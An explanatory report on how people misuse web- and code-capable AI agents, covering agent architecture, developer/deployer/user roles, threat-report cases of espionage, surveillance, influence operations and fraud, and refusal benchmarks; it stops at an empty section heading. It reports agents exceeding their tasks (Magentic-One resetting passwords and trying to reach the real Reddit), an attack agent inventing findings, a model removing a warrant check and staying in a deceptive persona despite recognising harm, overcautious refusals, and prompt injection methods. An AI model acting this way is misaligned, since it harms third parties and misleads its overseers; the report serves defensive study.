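# Misuse of general-purpose AI agents with web and code access, and the responsibilities of those who deploy and use them

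## What is a general-purpose agent, and who is involved in running one?

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that can browse the web, run code and act in other computer systems on a person's behalf. It works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out and reading the result until the task ends, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. It is called general-purpose because the same agent can do many different jobs, such as booking a trip, tidying a spreadsheet or checking a web server for security flaws. The large AI companies have sold such agents to the public since 2025.

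The same breadth lets people use agents for fraud, break-ins or harassment, and some have. The companies that train the models forbid such uses and try to detect them. The firms and individuals who deploy or use agents also have duties. Who could have prevented a particular harm depends on how the agent works and who controls each part of it.

### How the loop works

Suppose a bakery owner needs 500 cake boxes by Friday. She asks an agent to compare three suppliers and fill in the cheapest one's order form, but not submit it.

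The model receives her request along with a list of the tools it may use. A language model on its own can only produce text, so its first output is a short instruction, in effect "open the first supplier's website". Ordinary software around the model carries out that instruction and adds the result, as text or a screenshot, to what the model reads next. The model finds the price there and produces another instruction. The second supplier publishes its prices as a spreadsheet, so the model downloads the file and writes a few lines of code to calculate the cost of 500 boxes with delivery. The third shows trade prices only to account holders, so the agent pauses for the owner to log in. The model then compares the three totals, opens the cheapest supplier's form, types in the quantity and the bakery's address, and reports that the order is ready for her to check.

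Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the spreadsheet had failed to open, the model would probably have looked for the prices somewhere else. This persistence is the source of much of an agent's usefulness and some of the trouble it causes.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an early research system from Microsoft, shows both. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four helpers: one operates a browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The Orchestrator starts by writing down the known facts, the facts it still has to look up, and a plan. Before each step, it answers five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which helper should go next, and what instruction to give that helper. Once its count of stalled steps passes two, it drops the plan and writes a new one.

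Magentic-One was weak by present standards and completed 38% of the tasks on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Its agents still took steps that nobody had planned or asked for. When a configuration error kept them from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In other runs, they worked out that a test site was an imitation of the discussion site Reddit and tried to go to the real one. A few times they tried to recruit people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request. None of this did damage on the live web. The account suspension happened on a synthetic site, network restrictions blocked the move to Reddit, and the attempts to recruit people failed because the agents lacked the accounts or a human observer stepped in. To the operator of a real website,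 the repeated failed logins and password reset would have looked like an attempt to steal the account.

### What each tool contributes

The bakery task used a browser, a code tool and a login. OpenAI combined all three in one consumer product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it had a visual browser for clicking through pages, a text browser for quick reading, a terminal for running code, and connectors, which are links to accounts such as Gmail and GitHub. The tools shared one virtual computer, so the model could download a file from a web page, change it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

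An agent with a browser can click and type on nearly any page that a person can use, including the many websites that offer no interface for software. A code tool lets it handle data more accurately and in larger amounts. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an earlier agent released in January 2025, repeatedly misread long random strings such as account keys in tests because it copied them by sight from screenshots. A line of code copies such a string without error. Code also makes comparing three hundred suppliers hardly more work than comparing three.

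Credentials determine in whose name the agent acts. Once the bakery's owner has logged in, the supplier's website treats everything the agent does there as her own action. With ChatGPT agent, she would have taken over the browser to type her password, without the model having access to it. But cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor, would have stayed in the agent's browser for as long as each site allowed, unless she deleted them. An agent can therefore act with a person's authority on later visits without having the password.

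Memory lets an agent carry facts from one task to the next, such as a delivery address or which supplier was late last time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory turned off so that hostile web pages could not extract private details from it. OpenAI also limited the terminal's internet access to fetching images and certain datasets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explained that attacks on this product could do more harm than attacks on earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

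### The main products of late 2026

Later products run for longer and with less prompting. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It can work on a project for hours, start tasks on a schedule or when a message arrives, and, in its desktop version, click, type and move files on the user's computer.

In September OpenAI added "dots", agents that run continuously. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). When a dot looks for work unprompted, it may use only read-only tools, and users can write rules that block actions or require approval for them. OpenAI had withheld memory a year earlier but now promotes it. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, promises an agent that keeps learning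 its user's preferences and standards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved the same way. Its agent Claude Cowork organises files, does research, drafts reports and works across connected apps with little supervision, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work*. Cowork later gained its own browser in the desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* stresses that this browser is separate from the user's own tabs and logins, which limits what the agent can do on the user's behalf. Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max subscriptions have run in Anthropic's cloud and continue while the user's computer is off. Users can no longer choose to keep these tasks on their own machines, as Legouge (2026) reported in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*. Meta has a competitor called Muse.

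General-purpose agents are no longer specialist products. Anthropic merged Cowork into its ordinary chat app in September, as it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, so many people who signed up for a chatbot now have an agent. OpenAI's dots were off by default for large organisations at launch. By 2 December, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were on by default for those customers and available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. A company's staff may therefore be running agents before anyone in charge has decided that they should.

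### Developer, deployer and user

Running an agent always involves three roles. The developer trains the model and writes its usage policy, the rules on what people may use it for. The deployer sets up an agent and puts it to work or offers it to others. The user gives it tasks. One party often fills more than one role.

If the bakery's owner subscribes to ChatGPT, a consumer app, and gets a dot, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer, because it built the agent and offers it to her. She is the user, but she also does some of the deployer's work when she sets the agent up and gives it tasks. She chooses which accounts to connect and, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), gives the agent goals and defines what it can do on its own. For example, she might tell it to reorder boxes whenever stock runs low.

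Now suppose that the box wholesaler builds its own ordering agent on a developer's API, the interface through which other companies' software can call a model. OpenAI supplies a tool for running commands and a hosted computer environment for this purpose, so the wholesaler need not build those parts. OpenAI is still the developer, the wholesaler is the deployer, and its customers are the users. The wholesaler writes the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads before any customer's request, and decides which databases the agent may open. (OpenAI's documents call firms like the wholesaler "developers", which invites confusion with the company that trained the model.)

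This second arrangement gives people outside OpenAI more control, which has benefits and risks. When OpenAI opened Operator's model to such firms in March 2025, it warned that freedom to change the system message made it easier to get round the model's refusals, and that automated access could allow more spam or fraud. The deployer need not be a company with a compliance department. A single programmer with an API account can be both deployer and user, in which case there is no separate deployer to catch misuse that the developer's safeguards miss.

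Many workplaces fall between the two arrangements. An employer that buys ChatGPT Work runs OpenAI's agent, but OpenAI lets the employer's administrators decide who has access, which tools the agent can connect to and what actions it may take. OpenAI and the employer share the deployer's role, and the staff are the users.

Other people deal with the agent without having agreed to anything, such as a supplier whose website it visits or a stranger who receives its email. They may not know that an agent is involved. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index (a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT), ChatGPT agent attached a cryptographic signature to each web request. A website owner who checked the signature could tell that the request came from ChatGPT, but not who had set the task.

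### Three routes to harm

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by their source, and the same grouping fits agents in general. The user may ask for something harmful, such as the bakery owner telling the agent to flood a competitor with fake orders. The model may make a harmful mistake, such as ordering 5,000 boxes when she asked for 500. Or a website may be hostile, such as a supplier's site with text that makes the agent act against her interests.

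Only the first of these is misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an agent for a harmful or forbidden end. Mistakes can happen without bad intent, and they were common in early agents. OpenAI ran Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. Eight took only minutes to undo. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and models have changed a great deal since, but these errors give a fair idea of the mistakes agents ordinarily make.

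A hostile website attacks an agent through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message to turn the agent against the person it works for. This works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same form, as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page such as "forward the customer's details to this address" for part of the job. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent and only has to leave text where the agent will read it.

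How often planted instructions succeed depends heavily on the test. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model followed the planted instructions in 62% of them without defences and in 23% after training and other measures. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary browsing, because the scenarios were chosen to be hard. Six months later, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent, in its visual browser, ignored planted instructions in 95% of cases drawn from attacks by OpenAI's testers. When the attack required the agent to fetch private data, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an updated version of Operator. These tests did not include the separate monitors that OpenAI ran alongside the model.

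The three routes can leave the same traces. If an agent emails a customer list outside the company, its action log may show only a sent message, whether an employee asked for it, the agent picked the wrong recipient, or a web page planted the instruction. To tell these cases apart, investigators need records of the request and the pages the agent read as well as the action, and a dishonest user has an obvious reason to blame a planted instruction.

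### Dual-use skills and the trouble with rules

A skill or request is dual-use if it can serve both lawful and harmful ends. Looking for security flaws is the standard example, because a server's owner and an attacker go through many of the same steps. General-purpose agents have many such skills. An agent that can find a supplier's sales manager through web searches can also find the new address of someone who moved to get away from a former partner.

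A rule has to apply to something the developer can observe. OpenAI distinguished between the task, which is the user's goal, such as buying shoes, and the actions that lead to it, such as searching, going to the checkout and paying. Rules about actions are fairly easy to write. The main one is confirmation, in which the agent asks a person for approval before it makes a payment or sends an email. Confirmation helps against mistakes and hijacking because the person asked does not want the harm, but it does not stop a user who intends the harm, because that user will approve the action.

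Rules about tasks come closer to the problem, but they depend on the user's purpose, and the agent mostly has to take the user's word for that. The user can lie, or can split a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent. A developer can avoid having to judge purpose by banning a whole category of tasks. OpenAI barred Operator from trading stocks and trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers. Such bans are clear, but they also block legitimate tasks, such as paying rent. Operator's caution also made it refuse more harmless requests than GPT-4o, the model it was built on. It scored 55% on OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, where a higher score is better, and GPT-4o scored 90%.

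Removing a tool may limit an agent less than expected. When Fourney and colleagues removed the file-reading helper from Magentic-One and gave the system a task involving a PDF, the remaining agents looked for an online PDF viewer.

Narrow agents are easier to govern. The wholesaler's ordering assistant doesn't need a terminal or the open web, so the wholesaler can leave both out. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't restrict its access in the same way, because almost any tool or kind of website has a lawful use for some customer.

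## How have people misused agents?

Most public evidence about the misuse of agents comes from threat reports, in which a developer describes the accounts it has caught and closed. The fullest so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases range from hacks of government ministries to a network of fake dating apps. None involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The rest involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

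Criminals and spies used chatbots before they used agents. A chatbot can write a convincing email in fluent English or explain how to search a stolen mailbox, but a person still has to send the email and search the mailbox.

### What an agent adds to advice

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 showed that an agent can do that work itself. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.) Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. Its agents registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also ran commands on victims' computers and sorted hundreds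 of gigabytes of stolen data. In the email operation, the human operators stepped in mostly to revise the agents' written instructions, though people still chose the targets.

The agents also maintained the group's tools. When a security product began to detect a tool, agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, because people had to write a new one. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers can now rewrite tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

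Agents can also work on many jobs at once with nobody watching. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One suspected affiliate broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in, from the systems of more than 40 organisations. That took about 34 hours, and Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work. The operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen login to retrieve data, and left it to look around, write and run scripts, and repeat until it finished.

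Another affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Ordinary software can do this unattended, without an agent, once somebody has written it. An agent is more useful when the next step depends on the result of the last one, as it does inside an unfamiliar network.

An operation that lasts weeks depends heavily on what an agent can carry from one session to the next. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group probably based in Changsha, saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that an agent could resume an unfinished operation with everything learned so far. A lead agent divided the work among others running in parallel. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected material from websites, including public American military pages. Some of the group's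 research into security flaws continued while its operators were away.

GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes far fewer successes. The group took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Two of the group's operators were undergraduates, but both were studying computing, and one member of the group had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. This training and experience weakens the case as evidence that agents supply skills their operators lack.

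Other cases in the same report show more clearly how agents can make up for skills or staff that an operator lacks. The ShinyHunters operators may often not have understood the systems they had entered, and left the agent to work them out. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude for several days to run a recruitment effort among Arabic speakers in Syria. A French-speaking activist working alone got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and built a search site that exposed people linked to a political movement.

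Anthropic cautions that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. It also cautions that greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### The campaign of November 2025

Ten months earlier, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described the same method. A Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

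Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from looking to breaking in, using stolen passwords and choosing what data to take. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a count of tasks.

In one worked example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of the agent's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. In another, extracting a database took two to six hours of the agent's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. In both examples, the person's share of the total time was at most about 14%. But a minute spent approving a break-in matters more than a minute spent listing servers, so we can't infer from these shares who was in control.

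The agent also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90% figure includes the work that produced those false findings.

By 2026 some attackers routinely checked their agents' work for mistakes. A Russian-speaking criminal group re-tested whether its agents' findings gave working access before recording them. GTG-10007 tried its attack code on its own copies of the products it targeted, and the French-speaking activist had agents vet findings from several AI models. Anthropic published no error rate for these cases, so it is hard to say whether the models had become more reliable or the attackers had got better at catching mistakes.

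The method also became easier to copy. GTG-1002 had built its own software to connect Claude to freely available security-testing tools. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, public frameworks did much of the same work, and several of the groups it caught had used them.

### Surveillance

In the surveillance cases, the model often wrote software that other people then used. The largest example is Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant check from this feature at the consultant's request. Claude did not analyse the dossiers, and the platform uses other models on local machines,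 so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools and to analyse the data they collected. One had it write a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility but harvested the identities of social media users. The other used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

In some Chinese cases, the model took over routine office work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to extract material through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. In another case, one operator produced files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church from sources in several languages. Anthropic says this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

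The recruitment effort in Syria falls somewhere in between. A person ran the operation and wanted informants with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped pick out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families, drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to say next.

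### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic described nine such operations and rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six.

| Operation | What the model did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
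| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Built and helped run software for about 1,000 fake accounts; rewrote news | 2 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote and translated articles and broadcast text | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | 3 |
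| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote stories in fixed batches for an automated program | 3 |
| Network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Held live conversations in a real activist's name; wrote posts | 2 |
| Supposedly grassroots posts in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, profiles and testimony for a UN body | 3 |

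In seven of the nine cases, the model wrote material that people or ordinary software then used. The model's role went furthest beyond that in the MEK case, where an operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then used Claude to talk to the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know the account was AI-assisted.

The means of distributing text mattered more than the amount. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response. The operation with the highest rating had a radio station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) similarly found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably one of the main reasons.

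The covert campaigns that OpenAI described also used ChatGPT to produce text. Accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, used it to translate and write posts. Some were short comments produced in batches, then published by accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world.

An individual linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person used ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports.

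### Fraud

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. In one operation, very likely based in Cambodia, scammers used its models at all three. They advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who responded and sent them to Telegram. There, workers and automated replies encouraged them to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. Staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much they could still take from each victim.

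OpenAI believes this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those claims, and scam workers may exaggerate to their bosses.

A second group posed as lawyers and American law enforcement to people who had already lost money to fraud, and charged them fees, supposedly to recover the money. People ran the scam and used ChatGPT for text and images, mostly to translate and polish messages but also to produce fake lawyers' credentials.

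A Chinese app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. It advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep messaging. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas that talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, in about 2.36 million messages. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

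The personas only produced text, as a chatbot does, but the studio's software sent each message without a person approving it, and to the customer it seemed that somebody was replying. Whether a model is only writing or also acting therefore depends partly on what the deployer connects it to. The fraud was also hard to detect from a single conversation, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character.

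### Everyday misuse

Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse. Typical misuse is much harder to document. Neither developer's report has a case study of students handing coursework to an agent or of businesses using one to post fake reviews.

It is easy to imagine people using the agents now on sale to cheat on coursework or post fake reviews. A chatbot can write an essay, but an agent with a student's login could also open the course website, read the set texts, answer the quiz and submit the work. The college would see only activity from the student's account. An agent that can fill in an order form can also fill in a review form. These examples don't show how often such misuse happens. Colleges and review sites may be better placed than developers to find out, since they receive the finished work and can investigate suspicious accounts.

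The nearest documented case comes from Kenya, where the person behind the political posts used the same routine for retail brands, under a marketing persona. Claude turned a promotional message into tweets meant to look spontaneous, with a link in every fifth one. This is close to a fake review, since it passes off an advertisement as somebody's honest opinion. Anthropic says it fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to manipulate public discussion. However, this is only one account, and Claude wrote the tweets but did not publish them.

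In the threat reports, some misuse occurred alongside ordinary work. In two of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its normal business. A small Russian team that used Claude to build software for attack drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs.

Sometimes a harmful project consists of ordinary tasks. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude with browser agents to collect prices, merge spreadsheets and find suppliers, and had Claude draft the emails asking for quotes. Part of the purpose was to get European goods to Russian customers despite export controls. Anthropic acknowledges that such activity is hard to identify because each request looks ordinary by itself.

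### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

The developers chose which cases to publish, and notable cases make a poor sample. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide a broader sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers included only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had caught. Each account's record also had to contain enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. The researchers summarised each account's activity and picked out the techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

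The sample therefore leaves out attackers Anthropic missed, those it caught but knew little about, and those who used only other companies' models. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as a subset of those banned in that period but do not give the total. The percentages below apply only to these accounts and don't measure how common misuse is among Claude's users.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. It helped 560 (67%) develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. By contrast, agents carried out or coordinated attacks in most of the hacking operations in the September report. Two likely reasons for the difference are that Anthropic picked striking cases for that report and that many of those operations took place after the study ended.

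About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so using an agent was normal in this group, but what the agents did varied widely. An agent that writes malware on its user's own computer has acted, by creating and editing files, but has not yet affected a victim.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings rather than multiplying them so that a zero in one place, such as the lack of a known victim, would not reduce the whole score to zero. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

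The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed, and a change in which accounts left detailed records could have had the same effect. But they also found that requests to search for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more frequent, while requests for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access, became 8.6% less frequent. These changes are consistent with a small but real move towards live attacks.

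The study gives some support to the idea that agents make up for a lack of skill. The user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The number of techniques used was also a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how GTG-1002 linked its techniques together so that the agent could run most of the attack.

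### Counts from outside the companies

A public agency that helps victims can see attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them, about four a week, as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate had stayed roughly steady when the agency's head, Richard Horne, spoke at its annual conference the following year. Horne traced most of these incidents to hostile governments.

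These figures sort incidents by severity, so they can't show how many involved AI. But they suggest that the number of serious incidents in Britain was not rising steeply during months when Anthropic was seeing riskier use of its models. Attackers may have been using agents for work they would have done anyway, or for attacks too small to count as nationally significant. Some espionage also goes unnoticed and so isn't counted.

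On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more security flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covered an NCSC warning that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents since September in which attackers used agent frameworks built for security testing.

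Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total stays flat if existing attackers change their tools. The agency also said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The reported "marked rise" is useful evidence from outside the AI companies, although it is not a count. It also covers more than those companies' customers, because the NCSC pointed to cheap open models as well as illegally resold access.

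### Measuring uplift

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it, and looks at its speed, scale and depth. One ShinyHunters break-in illustrates speed: the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist who pursued 42 organisations alone illustrates scale. Anthropic defines depth less clearly, but it seems to mean how far an attacker can get into a system or a specialised subject. GTG-20006, for example, spent several days working out how a drone's stolen vision software operated. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judged that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals.

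Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't, and Anthropic's September report covers only the first group. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so its results with Claude can't all count as uplift. The figure of 2,100 sets of tokens also partly reflects how much the victim had stored, since a script can copy 2,100 records almost as easily as 20. It would be more informative to know how long a skilled person would have needed to find the database and write the script without AI.

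A fair test of how much agents help attackers would have similar people attack the same targets, with only some of them using an agent. Researchers could do this lawfully on copies of real networks, with volunteers of different skill levels assigned at random. The people without AI should still have scanners, public attack scripts and a search engine, because real attackers have them. Another group should have a chatbot that can give advice but can't act, so that researchers can separate the effect of the agent's ability to act from the effect of AI advice.

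The researchers would also have to count failures and the time spent checking false findings, which was a burden for GTG-1002. They would need to measure results, such as systems entered or data taken, because an agent can make many requests and achieve little. Even a careful trial would miss some things, because volunteers don't risk prison and a copied network may lack staff who notice something odd and stop the attack.

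Published cases offer a few hints about how much the models helped. The campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, so it did not depend on access to that model, though access may still have affected the quality or cost of the work. In another case, Anthropic judged that Claude gave mainly clerical help to a researcher working on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to weaker models.

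Fraud may be easier to measure. The dating-app studio put AI personas and paid workers in the same feed, and users could not tell them apart. If investigators obtained the studio's payment records, they could compare how much each kind of profile earned and what it cost to run. The comparison would be imperfect, because the workers also made video calls and used AI to suggest their replies, but investigators could use it to estimate how much money the studio gained by replacing people with Claude.

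## How often do agents refuse harmful tasks?

ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister came from the model itself. Refusal is the earliest safeguard against misuse, because it can stop a task before the agent has done anything. In tests published in 2026, the share of harmful tasks that agents refused ranged from zero for several small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to more than 90% for some of Anthropic's models. Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on what the tester asks for and what counts as a refusal.

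### How a model learns to refuse an action

Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to write harmful text. An agent also has to learn which actions to decline, and the harm may become clear only partway through a task. OpenAI (2025) addressed this when it replaced the model behind Operator, its early browser agent. It started from o3, which already had safety training, and trained it further on examples of harmful agent tasks to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, the new model refused every illicit task and every prohibited financial task, while the old model had refused 97% of each.

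Training of this kind needs a way to tell good runs from bad ones, which is harder for actions than for text. Suppose an agent refuses a harmful task immediately on one attempt, but on another opens a private page and starts to enter a password before stopping. A score based on the outcome may rate both attempts the same, because neither finished the task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) instead had another language model compare complete runs in pairs and pick the safer one. The agent attempted each task four times. Each attempt earned one point for every other attempt it beat and half a point for each tie, giving a score from 0 to 3. Training then made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

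The researchers also gave the agent a refusal tool that it could use at any step, and let it write out a safety check before acting. After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, refused 87% of harmful tasks in a test it had not trained on, up from 74%. Its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose only from 13% to 15%.

### Scoring what an agent does

Most later work on whether agents refuse harmful tasks grew out of *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). Earlier research had mostly tested whether a chatbot would give a harmful answer. *AgentHarm* tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful job, and whether it can. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories that include fraud, harassment, drugs and terrorism. Each task comes in four versions, with full or sparse instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for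 a total of 440.

In one task, the agent is told to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The tools are simulated, so the search returns invented sites and the email tool sends nothing. A short program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. Agents get partial credit for completing part of the task.

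A separate judge checks everything the agent wrote for refusals, because some agents refuse only after using several tools. The two scores are kept separate because an agent that fails for lack of skill can look safe. Each malicious task also has a harmless version (here, reporting a lost passport to a consulate) to measure how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse. The two scores still don't fully capture some behaviour. For example, GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task but then did something better, such as writing a post against self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it.

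In the first results, refusal rates ranged from 1.1% to 88.3%. Mistral Large 2 had the lowest rate and earned 82.2% of the marks for completing the tasks. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest rate despite being an open-weight model, so open models are not necessarily permissive. These figures are for plain requests, and the rates fell sharply when the researchers tried to get round the refusals. A system message telling the agent to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's rate to 82.6%, so a deployer can change how often a model refuses.

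Researchers still use AgentHarm, but their results are hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues recorded no refusals from unmodified GPT-4o, which had refused nearly half the tasks in 2024. They also recorded none from GPT-5, although it scored only 11% on the harmful tasks. An agent that accepted every task would probably have scored higher, so their count may have missed refusals that didn't use the refusal tool. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) instead reports the share of harmful tasks in which the agent took at least one forbidden action. On 101 AgentHarm tasks, that share ranged from 8.4% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to 51.5% for GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model.

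### What developers report about their own agents

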